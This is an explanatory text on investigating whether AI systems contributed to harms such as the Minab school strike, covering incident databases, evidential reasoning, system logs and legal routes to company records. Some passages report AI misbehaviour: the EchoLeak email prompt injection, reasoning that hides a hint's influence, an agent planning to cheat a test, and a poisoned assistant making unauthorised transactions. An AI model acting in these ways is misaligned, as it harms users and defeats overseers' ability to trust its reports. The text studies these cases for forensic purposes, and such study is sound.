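Incident databases have rules for what they include, but these are not standards of proof in the usual sense, because nobody holds a hearing or examines witnesses. When the evidence is mostly press coverage, the wording of entries can differ considerably, as it does for the Minab strike.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* is worded cautiously. Its title describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled targeting system as "reportedly" implicated, and its list of companies and victims starts with "Alleged". The description mentions "possible reliance on outdated target data" and states that the Maven system was used in the campaign's targeting workflow, which is a claim about the campaign, not the school. The entry relies on two press reports, including a Guardian article whose headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing" and adds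 that the truth is more worrying.

Further down the same page, however, software has categorized the incident. It entered "AI" in the field for the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk". It also put the incident under "lack of capability or robustness", although neither the title nor the description identifies a technical failure in the program. The word "presented" is a partial caveat, but a researcher who downloaded the database and counted the incidents with AI as the main cause would lose it.

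The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles and classifies them automatically. Its entries on the strike make much stronger claims. Machine-written text in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* states that the system's recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack on a school in Minab". The explanation given is that humans make the final decisions, but AI contributes directly to the harm by speeding up and informing them. This argument is about the whole campaign. It doesn't identify a recommendation to hit the school or give a reason to think the school would have survived without AI.

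The OECD monitor's second entry on the strike, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War*, includes machine-written reasoning that Maven "directly contributed to a lethal strike on a civilian target". One entry describes the system's task as recognising objects and the other as organising or recommending. A reader could count the school strike twice, or treat two automatic summaries as findings that corroborate each other. Both pages carry a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views, so it would be wrong to write that "the OECD found" that AI contributed to the strike.

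The inclusion rules may help to explain the difference. The AI Incident Database accepts mere allegations, so an editor can add an event and leave the cause open. The OECD's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. This would be a stricter test if somebody investigated each case. But when software applies the definition to news articles, labelling an event an incident asserts that AI led to the harm without any investigation, so the OECD's definition can produce more confident entries than the database's looser rule.

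### Better fields for contributing factors

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting form that would separate observation from explanation. It first asks what the system did or failed to do, and tells the reporter to avoid causal explanations at that point. A later part asks for suspected contributing factors, and the reporter can tick as many as apply:

- data, model or system issues
- deployment context
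- user behaviour
- organisational context
- governance or policy gaps
- external factors
- unknown

This list suits a targeting case because an old map, a hurried reviewer and a missing rule about checking schools could all have contributed, and the form allows more than one cause. Reporters would also file initial, follow-up and final reports under one number, so they could correct an early guess with later evidence.

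Other proposals handle causes differently. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission template that includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", which seems to assume the system was at fault. The OECD's separate framework for reporting incidents includes a question about whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error.

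The form that Sidhu and colleagues propose lets a reporter mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown, but not the system's causal role. For that, the only choices are "main contributing system" and "other contributing system". The instructions cover any system that "may have contributed", so a reporter would have to list a program that was running but perhaps made no difference as a contributor. An option for "used, effect unknown" would be easy to add. A field for what would probably have happened without the system would also help, even if most reporters left it blank, since a blank would show that nobody had looked into it.

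Even with better fields, a database entry based on press reports would be only a lead and could not establish that a program made a difference. But if an entry alleged, a year before a strike, that the program confused schools with barracks, it could help to show that the army or the company should have known of the risk. The number of entries about a system is less informative, because a rise may reflect more press attention rather than more harm.

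### Counting the same evidence twice

Investigators often have several weak pieces of evidence, and one way to combine them is with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, we multiply its odds by this ratio.

In an invented case, the claim is that a program supplied the coordinates of a bombed clinic. Before looking at the evidence, the investigator considers this as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A newspaper reports that the program supplied the coordinates. The investigator thinks such a report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A former officer says the same in an interview, and his statement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two are independent, then

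odds = 1 × 3 × 4 = 12, and probability = 12/13, or about 92%.

Now suppose the investigator learns that the officer was the newspaper's only source, and that the reporter checked nothing else. The article then adds nothing to the officer's statement, so the odds are 1 × 4 = 4, and the probability is 4/5, or 80%. The probability would still be 80% if three newspapers had each printed the officer's story without checking it, but an investigator who treated them all as independent would get odds of 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108, or a probability of 99%.

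Sources are often partly dependent. If the reporter had also seen a document that fitted the officer's account, the article might justify multiplying the odds based on his statement by 1.5. That would make the odds 6 to 1 and the probability 86%.

The result also depends on how likely investigators thought the claim was at first. If they had put it at 10%, the two independent items would raise it to 57%, which is enough for an English civil court. If the article only repeated the officer's account, the probability would be 31%, and the claim would fail.

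These ratios are judgments, and another investigator might reasonably give the officer a 2 or a 6. From even odds, his statement alone would then yield anything from 67% to 86%, so it would be a mistake to publish 80% as though someone had measured it. The calculation is still worth doing, because investigators have to ask how each source knows what it reports, which can be hard to find out. The Washington Post attributed its account of the Minab target list to several people familiar with the matter, but outsiders cannot tell whether they had each seen the list or had all read the same memo.

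People also tend to overrate a government's silence as evidence. If an army refuses to discuss its software in 95% of the cases where the software was involved and in 90% of those where it wasn't, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is about 1.06, so the investigator learns almost nothing from it. Silence would be more informative from an army that normally answers such questions.

### The Kargu-2 drone in Libya

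In 2021 a passage in a UN report led to news stories around the world about a drone that might have hunted people on its own. The report came from the Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors Security Council sanctions, including an arms embargo. It described fighting in 2020, when forces allied with the Tripoli government pushed back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

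New Scientist reported that drones might have attacked people fully autonomously for the first time. Other outlets went further and said a drone had hunted down a human target without being told to, and some reported a first killing by an autonomous drone.

The panel's text does not establish any of this. It names the Kargu-2 as an example of one kind of weapon in a sentence that also covers remotely piloted aircraft, and it does not identify a specific Kargu-2 attack or state that one killed anybody. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had an operator who chose the target, and the panel did not explain how it knew which mode anyone had used. STM's chief executive later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the report contained little to disprove it.

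The panel probably had no need to be more precise. It was looking for breaches of the arms embargo, so it needed to establish that the weapon was in Libya and who had sent it, not whether it had picked its own targets. The evidence was good enough for that purpose but much too thin to establish the autonomous attack described in the headlines. The news stories all relied on the same few sentences in the report, so reading twenty of them provided no more evidence of such an attack than reading the report once.

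## Records that show what the system did

The UN panel on Libya could not tell whether a Kargu-2 had picked its own target, but the drone's electronics may well have recorded the answer. A log is a system's automatic, timestamped record of what it received, produced and did. An investigator can use a good log to check whether a program nominated a building before or after the commander ordered the strike. Otherwise the investigator has to rely on memories, which can be badly wrong even when everyone is honest.

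### What to ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records investigators need when an AI agent causes harm. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser, but most of the list also applies to targeting software, feeds and chatbots. The paper groups the records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

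Activity logs record all of a system's inputs and outputs, including prompts and retrieved documents, with timestamps. Ezell and colleagues want a log for each component as well as for the whole system. A targeting program might classify an image, look up the site in a database and then rank it against other sites. If the program listed a school as a barracks, only the component logs would show which step introduced the mistake.

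System documentation includes the exact version in use, its settings, how the developer trained it and a log of changes. Investigators may also need access to the model itself. The change log matters because updates can have effects the developer didn't foresee. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and it later wrote that the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. If a chatbot running on GPT-4o had encouraged a killer that month, an investigator would want to compare their conversations before and after the update.

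Information about tools covers the outside services the system could use, what they returned and what state they were in at the time. For targeting software, the most important tool is probably the database of sites. If somebody has corrected an entry since the strike, the current database won't show what the software retrieved that day.

These records help separate explanations for the same output. Ezell and colleagues distinguish faults in the system's design or training, problems in its surroundings (such as a false document or a broken tool), and errors in how it handled a particular input. Public information is rarely enough to choose between them. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Outsiders know how the attack worked, but not whether Copilot mistook the instructions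 for the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include the non-sensitive details and that companies keep the rest for investigators who ask. But companies may delete these records before investigators ask for them. In 2025 Anthropic stored conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies, and it stored nothing for some business customers under their agreements. A UN mission may not have staff 30 days after a massacre, so someone should ask the company to preserve its records as soon as a link to AI looks plausible, whether or not the law requires the company to agree.

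### The tapes from the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Investigators faced a problem similar to that of investigating an AI system, though Aegis was not AI in today's sense, because a machine supplied data, several people interpreted it and passed it on, and a captain had a few minutes to decide.

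The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how investigators used data tapes from the ship that shot down the airliner. A courier took the tapes off the ship two days after the shootdown. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Virginia signed for them, copied them and extracted a second-by-second record. The investigators then combined this record with the crew's testimony in a single timeline.

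Several crew members remembered the plane descending, and later that day the ship reported that it had been at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. But according to the ship's tapes, the plane climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, and its speed was 383 knots. The crew of another US ship, the Sides, also remembered it climbing. The investigators traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after it was hit, as it fell towards the sea.

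The tapes also helped explain the mistaken identification. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code. An operator on the Vincennes received a military code and attributed it to the airliner, although Aegis recorded only a civilian code for that plane. He had selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. For almost 90 seconds, his equipment kept querying the area around the airport as the plane flew away. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground.

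Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data. That's largely right, but the machine's design may have contributed too, since a system can record the right data and still cause mistakes by making it hard to see. The captain relied on large screens that could not show altitude in real time, so he would have had to look at a small readout or ask someone. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested adding a display of whether a contact was ascending or descending.

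*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a later history by the director of the Navy's history command, describes another possible fault. In Cox's account, the captain asked about the plane by its track number, 4474, and was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet approaching its carrier, and the airliner had become 4131. An entry in the 1988 timeline fits this account. About two minutes before the launch, a crew member called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The original investigators offered other explanations for the reports of descent, such as stress or somebody reading out the range as an altitude. An investigator of a targeting program should therefore ask for the history of each target's identifier, since two people discussing "target 4474"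 may mean different buildings.

Even these excellent tapes left important questions open. Nobody could extract data from the display system, so the investigators couldn't determine what the captain and two of his senior officers had called up on their consoles. The tapes also couldn't show whether the captain would have held fire if he had known that the plane was climbing. Crowe and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, had the same log but disagreed about this. Crowe thought this one piece of information was unlikely to have been decisive, while Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

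### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's version number and its record of the last few seconds before the crash.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", its label for unknown objects, before changing briefly to "bicycle", back to "other", and then to "bicycle" again. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the label, so it lost the data that would have shown her moving steadily across the road, and it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next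 lane.

Uber's self-driving system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. It withheld braking for the first second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies because of concern about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the car was still going about 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian.

The intermediate labels in the log revealed a design fault, which Uber later fixed: the software discarded an object's history when its label changed. If the log had kept only the final label, investigators would have seen a correctly detected bicycle and a late alarm, and might have blamed poor sensors or the dark. The data were also detailed enough for Uber to simulate the crash with newer software.

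Other records covered the human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contained no interaction during the last 19 minutes. A camera inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before, and a streaming company's records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip. The records therefore established that both the software and its supervisor had failed. An inquiry into a strike would need equally good records of the people who reviewed the target, but an army is less likely than a car company to have filmed the people involved.

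### A minimum set of records

The table below lists the records an investigator should request for three kinds of system. The last column gives the causal question that would remain unanswered without each record.

| Record | Targeting support system | Ranked feed | Chatbot | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Software and settings in use when it nominated the site | Ranking model and its weights on that day | Model, developer's instructions and safety filters for each reply | Would the system in use then have behaved like the one available now? |
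| Inputs and their dates | Images, map entries and intelligence reports, with the age of each | The post, the user's connections and past activity | Whole conversation, files, stored memories and search results | Did the error start in the system or in the data it received? |
| Outputs with scores | Every nomination, with its time, score and rank | Score and position of each post for each user | Every reply, with any safety scores | Did the system produce the output, and did it do so before the decision? |
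| What the user saw | The screen, including warnings, identifiers and hidden fields | Posts that actually appeared on the user's screen | The reply as it appeared after filtering | Could the output have influenced this person? |
| Time spent reviewing | When the reviewer opened and closed the file, and which evidence they opened | Time the user spent on the post, and moderators on reports about it | Time before the user's next message, and staff time on any alert | Did anyone consider the output or check it? |
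| Approvals | Who approved the target, when and on what grounds | Decisions to leave the post up or promote it | Decisions to keep the account open after an alert | Whose decision let the output take effect? |
| Overrides | Nominations that people rejected or changed, with reasons | Posts that staff removed or demoted | Replies that filters or staff blocked | Would people have stopped a bad output of this kind? |
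| Later changes | Updates to the software, database or log after the strike | Changes to the ranking, and deleted posts | Model updates and deleted conversations | Has anyone altered the system or the evidence? |

Overrides are easy to overlook because they concern targets that nobody struck. But if a reviewer approved all of the last 500 nominations, his approval of the school is weak evidence that he examined it. The program might have been right all 500 times, so somebody should check a sample of the approvals. If the reviewer rejected 200 of the nominations, he would more likely have caught an obvious mistake, and the investigator should ask why he missed this one.

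Review times also need careful interpretation. An officer who approved a target in 20 seconds may have checked nothing, or may have studied the same building for an hour the day before. A log of which images and documents she opened would help distinguish these cases, though it couldn't show how carefully she examined each one.

### What each level of access allows

Investigators will rarely get everything in the table. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that access largely determines what an investigation can conclude. White-box access covers the trained model, its training data and the process that produced the model, which a developer usually has. Grey-box access covers the logs, prompts, databases and settings of a system in use, but not the model's internals, and is typical of an organisation that uses someone else's model.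 An investigator with black-box access can observe only inputs, outputs and timing.

The paper divides an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and sets out what investigators can do in each phase at each level of access. In its invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer collects the training data, saves a signed copy of the model and traces the behaviour to examples that someone had planted in the data, a finding it can report with high confidence. The firm has the logs and a copy of the database the assistant searched. It can show that a suspicious database entry doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its transaction checks ran as configured, so it can draw a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator has only transcripts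 and a version number, and the developer has since updated the model. The regulator can show a pattern of harmful answers but can't tell whether it came from the model or from what the assistant read, so its confidence is low.

A report can grade each claim separately in this way. It should also consider that nothing may have malfunctioned. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list as one possible cause a model that works as intended, without any attack, and still produces a harmful output. An example would be a targeting program that correctly retrieves an outdated map entry.

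After an air strike, the company that built the targeting program might have white-box access and the army grey-box access. A UN fact-finding mission would often have less than black-box access because, unlike users of a public chatbot, outsiders can't query an army's targeting program and may never see one of its outputs. They have to infer what the program did from other evidence, such as the crater.

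However, more technical access does not always give a better answer to the causal question. The confidence levels in the example concern why a model behaved as it did. If the question is whether a nomination changed a commander's decision, the model's internals may help little, and the most useful records may be an approval log and a planning document from the previous week. An investigator with limited bargaining power should probably ask for those first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that white-box methods, such as tracing an output to particular training data, provide indications rather than automatic proof. They describe their framework as a starting point that nobody has yet tested on a range of real investigations.

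Ranking evidence by how fast it disappears is useful at any level. Data in the memory of the chips that run a model may vanish within a single request. The full text that the model received, including any documents it retrieved, usually disappears with the request unless someone has set up logging in advance. Stored logs last longer, databases change as people edit them, and trained models and training data are the most stable. But the stable evidence is usually with the developer, where the people harmed are least likely to be able to get it.

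### Showing that a record is genuine

An investigator who receives a log also has to show that nobody has altered it. The usual method is to compute a hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function derives from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash. If the investigator records the hash on the day the file arrives, anyone can recompute it years later and check that the file has not changed.

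A hash cannot show that a log was accurate when investigators received it. An army could delete an embarrassing target nomination, hash the edited log and hand over both. The best protection is a second record that someone else controls. After the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB compared Uber's data with data from the recorders Volvo had built into the car and found them consistent. For a strike, an investigator might compare the program's log with the aircraft's flight data, radio recordings or the copy of the target list that another headquarters received.

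The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* describes a chain of custody as a record of where an item was from its collection until the trial, who handled it and why. A court may admit evidence with an imperfect chain, but judges give more weight to evidence with a strong one. A former officer who leaks a target list may have broken the chain before the investigator saw the list, so the investigator should write down how the officer got it, where he kept it and who else had a copy.

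NGOs and UN missions often work from public material instead, such as satellite images, videos and social media posts. The main guide to using it is OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), where "open source" means publicly available. To use this material in court, lawyers must typically establish its authenticity and chain of custody, and OHCHR warns that it cannot count as reliable if investigators collected or preserved it using unsound methods. According to the summary in AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol*, investigators should also identify the type of investigation and its end goal, such as a criminal trial. For a ranked feed, a saved copy of the page containing a hateful post, with its address, the time of capture and a hash, is much better evidence than a screenshot. Even a perfect copy would show only that the post existed, because the company alone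 may know how many people saw it and why the algorithm showed it to them.

With AI systems, investigators face the further difficulty of linking a genuine output to the version that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing capability "model version attestation", meaning a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved data behind it. Without it, an investigator who tests a chatbot a year after a killing usually can't be sure of testing the same version the killer used.

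### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a targeting system includes a language model, this text could look like the most valuable record, but it may not show what led to the model's output. For example, if the model ranks a building as a likely barracks and its reasoning mentions trucks in the yard, the trucks may have had little to do with the ranking.

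Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular wrong answer is correct. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the hint changes the model's answer, but the written reasoning reads like an independent argument and gives no sign of the hint's influence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. In the barracks example, the hint might be an old database entry labelled "military", and an investigator who trusted the reasoning would study the trucks and miss the entry.

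A model's written reasoning may also be an unreliable record of how it reached a decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that models can keep producing reasoning long after settling on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that a model's reasoning can appear faithful while omitting key factors. *Position* (2026), which proposes training models to be more consistent with their own explanations, accepts that written reasoning is not guaranteed to match the process behind a decision.

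Models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, according to *Lie to Me*, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A long calculation of flight times is therefore probably more trustworthy than a few sentences justifying a yes-or-no label. Reasoning can also be incriminating. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat on a test, which would have been hard to detect from the answer alone. But the same research found that penalising models for such thoughts can teach them to hide the behaviour, so the absence of a bad plan from the text is much weaker evidence than its presence.

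An investigator should treat the system's written reasoning as a source of hypotheses and test them against the logged inputs. If the text mentions trucks, rerunning the system with the trucks removed from the image would help show whether they affected the ranking.

The written reasoning may also have affected the strike, whether or not it was accurate. An officer who read a fluent paragraph about trucks in the yard may have found it convincing and approved the target, even if the trucks played no part in the model's ranking. To find out, the investigator would need to know whether the reasoning appeared on the officer's screen and whether she opened it.

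## Who can obtain the records

The army or company that ran an AI system usually holds its records, and investigators usually have no general right to see them. They may still get some, depending on who they are and which country the records are in. It makes sense to start with methods that need no legal power, because they are quick and help make later demands more precise.

### Public sources, cooperation and preservation

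Anyone can search public sources. For a targeting program, these include contracts, budget documents, sales demonstrations and officers' speeches. These sources can show that an army had the program and roughly how it worked, but rarely what it produced on a particular day. Freedom of information requests can yield more, but slowly. The journalist Azmat Khan began asking the Pentagon for its assessments of reported civilian casualties in 2017, and the New York Times had to sue before it could publish more than 1,300 of them in 2021. The assessments were summaries that officers wrote after the strikes, and agencies can withhold anything still classified.

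The next step is to ask whoever has the records, which can work well. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), Facebook had voluntarily given the IIMM, the UN's evidence-collecting body for Myanmar, about 1.5 million pages in 13 batches. But a company that cooperates voluntarily decides what to look for and when to stop. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that AI providers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence to outsiders, so each investigator has to negotiate one.

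A request to preserve records should go out at the same time, since it takes little effort and the company can comply without revealing anything. Facebook kept some of its deleted Myanmar content because the IIMM had asked it to. A UN mission can't compel a company to preserve records, but a US government agency can require a communications provider to keep them for 90 days, and then for another 90, while the agency seeks a court order. Anyone who expects a lawsuit in the United States must generally keep the relevant evidence, so a letter from the victims' lawyers may be more effective than one from the UN.

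Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a party has obeyed an order to preserve evidence. In January 2020 the International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence related to the genocide case against it. According to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), the court found in its judgment of November 2026, almost seven years later, that Myanmar had violated this order.

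### The Gambia's request to Facebook

The best-known attempt to force a technology company to hand over evidence of an atrocity began on 8 June 2020, when The Gambia applied to a federal court in Washington. It relied on a US law, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, which lets a court order a person or company in its district to provide testimony or documents "for use in a proceeding in a foreign or international tribunal". Any "interested person" can apply, and The Gambia was already suing Myanmar at the International Court of Justice.

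In 2018 Facebook removed hundreds of pages and accounts that it linked to Myanmar's military. Some had innocuous names, such as "Let's Laugh Casually", and covertly spread the army's messages. Facebook kept copies of what it removed. The Gambia later asked for 12 categories of documents and communications from accounts tied to Myanmar officials, for the records of Facebook's internal investigation, and for sworn testimony from a company representative.

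Facebook (2020) replied that it was willing to help hold people in Myanmar accountable, but that complying with the request would break the Stored Communications Act. This 1986 law bars companies that carry the public's messages from disclosing their contents, with some exceptions. It covers messages in "electronic storage", which includes copies kept "for purposes of backup protection". The central question was whether a post that Facebook had deleted but still had on its servers was a backup.

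In September 2021, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui decided that the content Facebook held was not a backup, because the original no longer existed. He ordered Facebook to produce the content and the records of its investigation, but refused the request for testimony because it was too burdensome. According to the American Society of International Law, he wrote that withholding the material would mean "throwing away the opportunity to understand how disinformation begat genocide".

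Facebook objected, though it agreed to hand over public posts and their metadata. On 3 December 2021 District Judge James Boasberg ruled that The Gambia could not have the private pages and messages. He reasoned that a backup is a copy kept in case of loss, and that Facebook kept these copies partly to restore an account after a successful appeal. He also worried that the opposite rule would let a company remove a user's legal protection by closing the account, then give the messages to anyone it chose.

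The Gambia tried again, arguing that neither foreign officials nor people whom Facebook has banned for breaking its rules count as "users" under the act. In *Republic of the Gam. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments, noting that the ban on disclosure does not mention users. The legal news service Mealey's (2023) reported that the two sides settled part of the remaining dispute in January 2023. The judge closed the case that August, more than three years after The Gambia had applied.

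Boasberg's worry about account closures seems reasonable, but his ruling kept private the messages of officials accused of using Facebook to stir up hatred of the Rohingya. He knew of no earlier decision on whether content a company has deleted counts as a backup, so a higher court could still read the act differently.

The Gambia still had useful material from Facebook when it argued its case in 2026. In TRT World's *'Most comprehensive genocide case ever'* (2026), a member of its delegation said that a senior Meta executive's affidavit confirmed why the company had removed the pages of Myanmar's top general and others. The Gambia also used the IIMM's analysis of hate speech on Facebook, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. Facebook's voluntary cooperation with the IIMM, a UN body, may therefore have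 helped The Gambia at least as much as the lawsuit did.

The Gambia wanted evidence of what officials had said and intended. An investigator studying the feed would need records showing how many people saw each post and why the algorithm showed it to them. These records are probably not the "contents" of a message, so the Stored Communications Act might be less of an obstacle. But a UN fact-finding mission would itself struggle to use § 1782, because the US Supreme Court held in 2022 that the law covers only governmental or intergovernmental bodies that adjudicate disputes.

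### Suing under the EU's product liability rules

Some claimants in Europe will soon find it easier to get evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply with the disclosure order, the court must presume that the product was defective.

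Under the directive, the claimant must still prove that the defect caused the harm, but the court must presume causation if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

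This is a sensible way to decide who pays when one side has all the evidence. But a judgment that rests on a presumption is weaker evidence of what happened, so a UN mission that cites such a judgment should check how the court reached it. The directive also helps only people with claims under the law of an EU country, which will often exclude the families of people killed elsewhere.

### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

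The EU AI Act requires record-keeping before anyone sues. Under Article 12, "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and border control, must be able to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the log must at least include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The act has no such list for other high-risk systems, so a company might comply without recording what a reviewer saw on the screen.

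Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require both the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the organisation using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator who arrives after a year may therefore find the documentation of how the system was supposed to work, but no logs of what it did. National regulators can demand the logs, but the act does not give UN missions or NGOs that right.

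Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must normally report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. If someone has died, it must report even if it only suspects a link. The definition of a serious incident covers harm to which a system "directly or indirectly leads" (quoted in European Commission, 2025, draft guidance), so the duty applies even when a human decision comes between the system and the harm. If police fatally shot a man whom a program had wrongly flagged as armed, the provider would have to report a suspected link even though an officer fired.

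The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This could preserve the version an investigator needs for a replay. However, the process depends on the provider suspecting its own system, and the provider reports to the authorities of the EU country where the incident occurred. If a European system contributed to a massacre in Africa, there would apparently be no authority to report to.

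Most of this is not yet in operation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The logging and retention duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for policing, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. Models already on the market by then get a grace period unless their design changes significantly. Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026. But it does list the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so companies probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

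Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including the models behind popular chatbots, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report within ten days if the model caused a death or there is reasonable suspicion that it did, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

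These duties do not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. The exclusion depends on the use, so if a police force adopted an army's program for ordinary law enforcement, the act would cover that use.

### Data for researchers

Researchers can also obtain records about ranked feeds under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it asks the platform for the data, which can include non-public material such as how often the platform recommended a post. The platform can ask for changes to the request if disclosure would endanger its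 security or trade secrets.

The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or how well platforms reduce them. A study of incitement in Germany would qualify, but a study of the same algorithm's effects in Myanmar might not, unless the researcher could explain its relevance to risks in the EU. Article 40 also gives researchers, including some at NGOs, access to public data without this vetting. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

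### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these much more narrowly than the European rules do. It covers certain deaths and injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even then, the model must have done something specific, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. A chatbot that helped a gunman plan the murder of ten people would normally fall outside the law.

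The California definition also contains causal tests. It excludes information that was publicly available in similar form from another source, and harm to which the model did not "materially contribute". These are reasonable limits on liability, but they are awkward in a reporting rule, because the developer has to judge what would have happened without the model before anyone else has seen the evidence. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

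New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's usual 15 days. Neither law would produce many reports about atrocities. California's rules for companies testing driverless cars are a better model in that they have long required a report of any collision that causes injury, death or damage, whoever was at fault. The company therefore does not have to decide whether its software was the cause.

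### Parliaments and whistleblowers

A legislature can sometimes see records that a court cannot. Committees of the US Congress can subpoena witnesses, and some have staff with security clearances. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages of records for its study of the CIA's detention and torture of prisoners. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in 2014, but the full report of more than 6,700 pages remained classified. An inquiry like this needs a majority willing to start it, and the government can delay it for years or restrict what it publishes.

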